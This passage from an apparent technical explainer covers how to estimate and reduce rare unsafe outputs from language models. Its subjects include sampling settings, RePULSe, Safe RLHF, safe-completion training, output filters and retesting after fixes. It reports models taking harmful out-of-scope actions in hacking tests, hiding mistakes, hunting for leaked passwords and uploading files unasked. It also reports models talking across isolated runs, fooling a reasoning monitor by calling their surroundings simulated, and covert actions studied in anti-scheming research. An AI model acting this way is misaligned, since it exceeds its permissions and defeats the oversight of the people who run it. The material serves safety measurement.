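Comparing Anthropic's and AISI's results suggests that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in at most 1% of runs. The two teams counted different things, which may explain some of the gap, but a single failure rate for either model would be misleading.

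Some models may also have recognised that these were simulations. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to real exercises. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as intended), while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' lower rates, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

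Claude models, like OpenAI's, have become more likely to notice when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found this awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

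### Incident counts and the number of runs

An incident rate is the number of runs with an incident divided by the number of runs in which one could have happened. In AISI's July tests, incidents occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. For Mythos 5, the rate was nine of 43, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%. XenoSpectrum's figures imply one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. These rates apply to hacking exercises with internet access on and some safeguards off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

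For the earlier Claude incidents, the right number of runs is much harder to determine. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident in records that this search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million records of all kinds. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The possible rates differ enormously:

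| Records counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from the first search | 6 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million in total | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The table does not show how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has both a hacking task and a way to reach one. Most of the records probably involved no such opportunity, so that likelihood could be much higher than any figure in the table.

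The search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of how many unknown incidents the search would catch. Anthropic separately found that new monitors reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, one of these four. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Such a monitor would undercount failures for which the model gives a plausible excuse.

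OpenAI's six disclosures of September 2026 give no rate. Besides the altered summaries, Fried and Sabin list models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked passwords to online services, and uploaded files to public websites without asking. Some of the reports include a count, such as the 27 summaries or the two occasions on which models uploaded data or an image, but the article doesn't give the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that all six came from training or evaluation, so even with totals they wouldn't show how often customers encounter such behavior.

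One of the six also casts doubt on the common assumption that test runs are independent. Models working on supposedly separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through an internal OpenAI file store. If runs communicate, 100 of them may provide much less evidence than 100 independent runs, and the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

The number of disclosures also depends on how hard a company looks and what it chooses to publish. OpenAI simultaneously introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected case for review, which could increase the number of published incidents even as the models become safer. Outsiders could estimate an incident rate if companies also published how many runs they searched, how many of those gave the model an opportunity to cause the harm, and what share of deliberately planted cases the search detected.

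## Lowering the probability and measuring what is left

A developer who has measured a rare failure can change how the program picks tokens, train the model further, or put a filter between the model and its users. All three can make unsafe outputs much rarer. The remaining risk depends on details that the developer can't infer from the method alone, so the developer must measure it again after every fix.

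### Making outputs impossible

Only plain sampling leaves every output with some probability. Truncation and greedy decoding make many unsafe outputs impossible.

How much truncation removes depends on its rule. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. In the earlier example with three opening tokens at temperature 1, a total of 95% would keep only "I" and "Sorry", so the program could never draw "Sure". Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so it would also keep "Sure" if that number were three. Lin and colleagues found a similar difference when they searched for harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Under top-k, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time for every k they tried, notably more often than under top-p.

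Top-p sampling keeps an unsafe opening if the more probable tokens add up to less than the cutoff. For example, if refusing openings add up to 94% and "Sure" has the other 6%, a 95% cutoff keeps "Sure", and the tokens that follow it may all be probable enough to keep. Truncation also scales up the probabilities of the kept tokens, so any unsafe answer made only of kept tokens becomes slightly more likely.

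*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of these settings on a version of Olmo-3-7B. With top-p at 90%, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports these rates on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse:

| Temperature | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% |
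| 1.0 | 3.4% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% |

Greedy decoding was no safer than sampling at moderate temperatures. The rate of unsafe outputs dropped at temperature 1.6, but this wasn't an improvement because the model was writing gibberish. Replacing top-p with a top-k of 50 at temperature 1.0 raised the rate from 3.4% to 4.1%.

Other tests also found that temperature matters more than truncation. In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for a small DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changing top-p and top-k made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that looser truncation reduced safety somewhat, but less than a higher temperature did. The effect of temperature also varies between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts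 Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising it from 0 to 0.7 made all the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

These averages mostly reflect prompts that often produce unsafe answers. Truncation should help most with failures that require sampling an improbable token, but tests of this kind are too small to detect those failures.

A developer can change the token probabilities at the start of an answer instead of cutting tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeDecoding, which shifts the first few token choices towards those of a copy of the model with extra safety training. This makes the model less likely to start an answer without refusing, but when it does, the answer is as dangerous as before.

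### What greedy decoding does to a small risk

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to an unsafe answer either almost always or almost never. Suppose that "Sure" has a probability of 40%, "I" 35% and "Sorry" 25%, and that only "Sure" leads to an unsafe answer. Sampling would produce a refusal 60% of the time, but greedy decoding picks "Sure" every time. On a prompt where "Sure" has a probability of 1%, greedy decoding never picks it.

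Of the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues sent to Llama-3.1-8B, five had an unsafe greedy answer. In a product that used greedy decoding, everyone who sent one of those five would get an unsafe answer, and anyone who found one could share it. Repeating the other 308 wouldn't produce an unsafe answer, but rewording them might, because each wording has its own greedy answer. If every rewording had an independent 1.6% chance of producing an unsafe answer, someone who tried 25 of them would get at least one 33% of the time.

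Larsen's greedy answers probably varied because of rounding, which can depend on other users' prompts. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a server processes many users' prompts together, and that the mix of prompts can change the order in which it adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Engineers have written software that prevents this, but it runs more slowly.

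The main argument of *Stochastic CHAOS* is against testing models this way. A greedy test records zero risk for any prompt whose greedy answer is safe, whatever the probability of the other answers. If that hidden probability is 1%, a user who draws 16 answers has about a 15% chance of getting an unsafe one. Joshi and colleagues propose an index for the share of the risk that a greedy test misses:

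index = (failure rate with k samples − greedy failure rate) / failure rate with k samples

They give these figures for eight samples per prompt, among others:

| Model | Greedy | At least one failure in 8 samples | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 0.89 |

Joshi and colleagues say the trend in these figures comes from their simulations, so the table illustrates their argument better than it supports it. They conclude that stronger models have more hidden risk, but the gap between the two failure rates is almost the same for the last three models, at 25 or 26 percentage points, and the index rises because the greedy rate falls. DeepSeek-R1-Distill still has the lowest failure rate in the table when eight answers are drawn.

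Angell and colleagues found a large gap in real samples, so the case against greedy testing doesn't depend on those figures. A test should use the same settings as the product. If the product uses greedy decoding, a greedy test is appropriate, but the tester needs far more prompts and wordings because repeating one prompt adds little information.

### Training on the failures that sampling misses

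Ordinary reinforcement learning stops reducing a failure once the model hardly ever produces it in training. RePULSe, the method that lowered the probability further in the DistilGPT2 experiment, uses a second model to keep finding bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues train the main model to minimise

loss = −(average reward of its own outputs) + α × (average of log P(x) over low-reward outputs)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second pushes down the probability P(x) of bad outputs, and α sets its strength. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, since higher ones damaged the model's average performance too much. The low-reward outputs come from the distribution

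P(x) × exp(−b × r(x)) / Z

where r(x) is the reward, b sets how strongly the distribution favours bad outputs, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Because P(x) is part of the formula, training concentrates on the bad outputs that the model is most likely to produce.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly. Each update therefore has four steps:

1. Draw outputs from a proposal model, which starts as a copy of the main model.
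2. Train the proposal model to match the low-reward distribution more closely, with an objective that favours covering many kinds of bad output over repeating one.
3. Reweight the proposal's outputs, as in importance sampling, to correct for the remaining mismatch.
4. Draw outputs from the main model and update it with both terms of the loss.

In the two-outcome example, ordinary reinforcement learning lowers a small unsafe probability p at a rate of about p². If nearly all the low-reward samples are unsafe, the second term lowers p at a rate of about α × p, so every tenfold reduction takes equally long. With α at 0.1, each tenfold reduction takes about 23 units of training, while ordinary training needs about 90,000 units to get from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The slowdown returns once unsafe outputs become rare even among the low-reward samples.

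Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on two larger models, using 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary:

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Answer counts as bad if its reward is | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test on new prompts | 10,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,500 prompts, 4 answers each |
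| Repeated training runs | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than the standard methods, although for the smaller model this was true only at the lower rates of bad output. Each RePULSe update takes about twice as much computation because it needs two sets of samples, so Zhao and colleagues ran half as many updates for RePULSe as for the other methods. Having fewer updates made little difference here because training had nearly converged. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training converge more slowly, RePULSe did much worse than the other methods when they had twice as many updates.

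They also attacked both models by adding an optimised string of 10 tokens to each of 10 harmful prompts, then sampling 1,000 answers. An attack counted as successful if any answer was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but 10 prompts are too few to show by how much.

The failures in these tests were not extremely rare. As another measure, Zhao and colleagues used the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3% of the larger one's. They chose these shares to have rewards similar to those of the bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates. At 0.01%, a test of 50,000 answers contains about five bad ones, so the results don't establish whether the method still works at one in a million.

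The training and the test used the same reward model to identify bad outputs, so if it scores some harmful answers as acceptable, training doesn't suppress them and the test doesn't count them. Zhao and colleagues add that a model which is already very safe may give the proposal too little to learn from. At a large scale, the proposal would also be a capable model trained to produce harmful outputs, and someone could steal it.

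### Why a limit on average harm doesn't limit each output

Some training methods set an explicit limit on harm. Safe RLHF, for example, uses a separate cost model to score how harmful each answer is. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average score at or below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, low scores on safe answers can offset high scores on unsafe ones.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a safe answer has a cost of −10 and an unsafe one has a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5, which is below the limit of zero. With those two costs, a model could answer unsafely two-thirds of the time and still meet the limit. They also started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half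 of its answers were unsafe, and training it with the average limit didn't make it safer.

The proposed remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so that very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe answers in the same experiment. The method aims to make every answer safe, but plain sampling cannot guarantee this because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

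In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a cost between 0 and 1 and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the best possible model's average cost within a chosen margin of the limit. They state that the method enforces safety on average, not for each sample.

If costs can't be negative, a limit on the average cost does restrict how often failures happen. When the average is at most 0.01, no more than 2% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or higher, because 2% of answers at 0.5 already bring the average to 0.01. To guarantee a rate of one in a million, the average would have to be at most 0.0000005. It can't be that low if harmless answers also have small costs, and Pandit and colleagues' cost model gave two safe answers scores of 0.05 and 0.35.

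*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that training will meet the limit with high probability. The limit still applies to the average, so the guarantee does too.

### Fewer failures and milder ones

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports one of the largest measured reductions. The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The average rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. At that rate, o3 would still take a covert action in about four of every 1,000 similar tasks. Some of the reduction may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

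A developer can also try to make the remaining failures less harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. If such a model misjudged a dangerous request as innocent, it answered in full. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the user's apparent intent:

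reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A general explanation without dangerous detail can receive a high reward, and so can a refusal that suggests a safe alternative.

In a test of GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of the GPT-5 answers that broke the safety rules carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. If both models had broken the rules equally often, GPT-5 would have produced about two-thirds fewer of these more serious failures, and it also broke the rules less often.

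These two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in the type of safety training. On the biological prompts, the new pair were about equally safe, but the model with safe-completion training was more helpful. In a separate comparison on illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and rated a third fewer as clearly unsafe. On openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, however, an automatic grader found slightly more failures after safe-completion training, though they were probably less severe.

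The formula can favour a mild violation. An answer with a safety score of 0.8 and full marks for helpfulness scores 0.8 overall, while a perfectly safe answer that is half as helpful scores 0.5. Developers who use this training should therefore report how severe the failures are as well as how common. The main tests drew only four answers per prompt, so they provide little evidence of how severe the very rare failures are.

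### What a filter lets through

A filter checks each output before the user receives it and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. If the model's harm probability is p and the filter misses a share m of the unsafe outputs, the chance that an unsafe output reaches the user is

p × m

If a model's output is unsafe with probability p = 1 in 10,000 and a filter misses m = 5% of unsafe outputs, the probability that an output is unsafe and gets past the filter is p × m = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000. The calculation is correct only if m is the miss rate on this model's own unsafe outputs. A benchmark's miss rate may be much lower, because its examples may be more obvious.

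The miss rate can also change when the model does. Suppose that the model produces plain and disguised unsafe answers:

| Kind of unsafe answer | Probability | Filter misses | Reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Disguised | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 41% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If more safety training removes the plain answers, the harm probability falls tenfold. But the risk to the user falls only from 5.0 to 4.1 in a million, because the filter was already catching nearly all the answers that training removed. A developer who used the filter's old 5% miss rate would calculate 0.5 in a million, about eight times too low.

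A more elaborate filter can draw several answers and pass on the one that looks safest. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters of this type with up to 64 queries to the model per prompt. The simplest one chose the answer with the lowest risk score based on keywords. It left these shares of harmful answers:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
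|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that harmful rates level off above zero, at what they call a harm floor. The smallest model's results in the table fit that description. For the largest model, the rate fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, only a little more slowly than before. A steady decline would look much the same over this range, so a test that stops at 64 queries can't establish that there is a floor.

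Their theory doesn't establish a lower limit above zero either. It states that some probability of harmful output remains for any fixed number of queries, but that probability could shrink towards zero as the number grows. The result also can't apply to a filter that can replace any answer with a stock refusal, because such a filter could block all harmful output by always refusing. Always refusing would make it useless, but a less extreme version could refuse only when no answer looked safe enough.

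The adversarial prompts and the keyword rule used to identify harmful answers are two more reasons not to read these percentages as rates for an ordinary product. False alarms from the keyword rule could produce an apparent floor on their own. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

### The claim of almost-sure safety

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim nearly the opposite. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, they present InferenceGuard, a method they say produces safe answers with a probability approaching one, without retraining the model.

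The method gives each answer a safety budget. As the model writes, a cost function scores the partial answer, and the program subtracts each cost from the budget. Costs can't be negative, so the budget never grows. If the budget runs out, the answer in theory receives an infinite penalty. The program looks for a way of choosing tokens that minimizes the average penalty.

The infinite penalty makes the guarantee possible. If an answer had even a one-in-a-billion chance of exhausting the budget, the average penalty would be infinite, so any strategy with a finite average penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. The guarantee is compatible with softmax, which gives every token some probability, because the program, like truncation, can reject tokens.

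The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The cost function recognises every harmful answer. If it gives a harmful answer a low cost, that answer stays within the budget and the guarantee permits it.
- Every prompt has at least one answer that stays within the budget, such as a refusal.
- The program finds the best strategy, or at least one with a finite average penalty.

A perfect filter would also need the first assumption, and no judge discussed so far comes close to satisfying it. The third assumption is also hard to meet. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty, relies on a small trained network to predict which partial answers will turn out well, and compares a limited number of candidates. If all the candidates are unsafe, the one it chooses will be unsafe too.

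InferenceGuard achieved a safety rate of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, which leaves about one answer in 11 unsafe. It achieved 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, but by the rule of three, even 1,000 safe answers in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Ji and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Dutt and colleagues' floors because the theorem assumes a reliable way of recognising harm, which the filters in the experiments didn't have.

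### Measuring again after a fix

Retesting only the prompts that failed makes almost any fix look effective. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and a tester draws 100 answers to each. About 95 prompts will produce at least one failure, and the average failure rate measured on those 95 will be just over 1%. If the tester draws new answers to the same 95 prompts without changing the model, the rate will fall to about 0.1%. The first rate was inflated because the tester selected prompts that had failed by chance, and the second test shows their real rate.

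To test whether a fix has made an unsafe output less likely, the developer needs prompts that were not used to find the failure or design the fix. These should include new wordings of the original request, since the fix may work only for the wording used in training, and new requests of the same kind. The developer should run the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, with the product's sampling settings, to separate the effect of the fix from the effect of the new prompts.

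The same judge should also score both versions, using the same threshold for what counts as unsafe. If the fix used a reward model or a filter, the judge should be different from it, because training may have taught the language model to produce harmful answers that the reward model or filter misses. A fix can also change the judge's error rate, so people should check a sample of its labels for each version.

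Importance sampling has the same problem. If a proposal model supplied the bad outputs for training, the kinds of failure it missed are the most likely to remain, and an estimate that uses the same proposal will probably miss them again. A proposal built differently, or direct sampling where the failure is common enough, gives a more independent check.

The test after a fix has to be large enough to detect a difference. If the old version fails three times in 30,000 draws and the new one never fails in the same number, the fix may have done nothing. Even if both versions had the same failure rate, a total of three failures would all come from the old version one time in eight. With 300,000 draws from each version, 30 failures before the fix and three after would be strong evidence of an improvement.

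Finally, the developer has to check whether the failures have moved. Preference training can shift probability from one bad answer to another, and a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may still answer it in another language or halfway through a long task. The test should cover other kinds of harm, longer conversations and any tools the model can use. It should also include harmless requests, because a model can lower its failure rate by refusing everything or by writing nonsense, as Olmo did at a temperature of 1.6.
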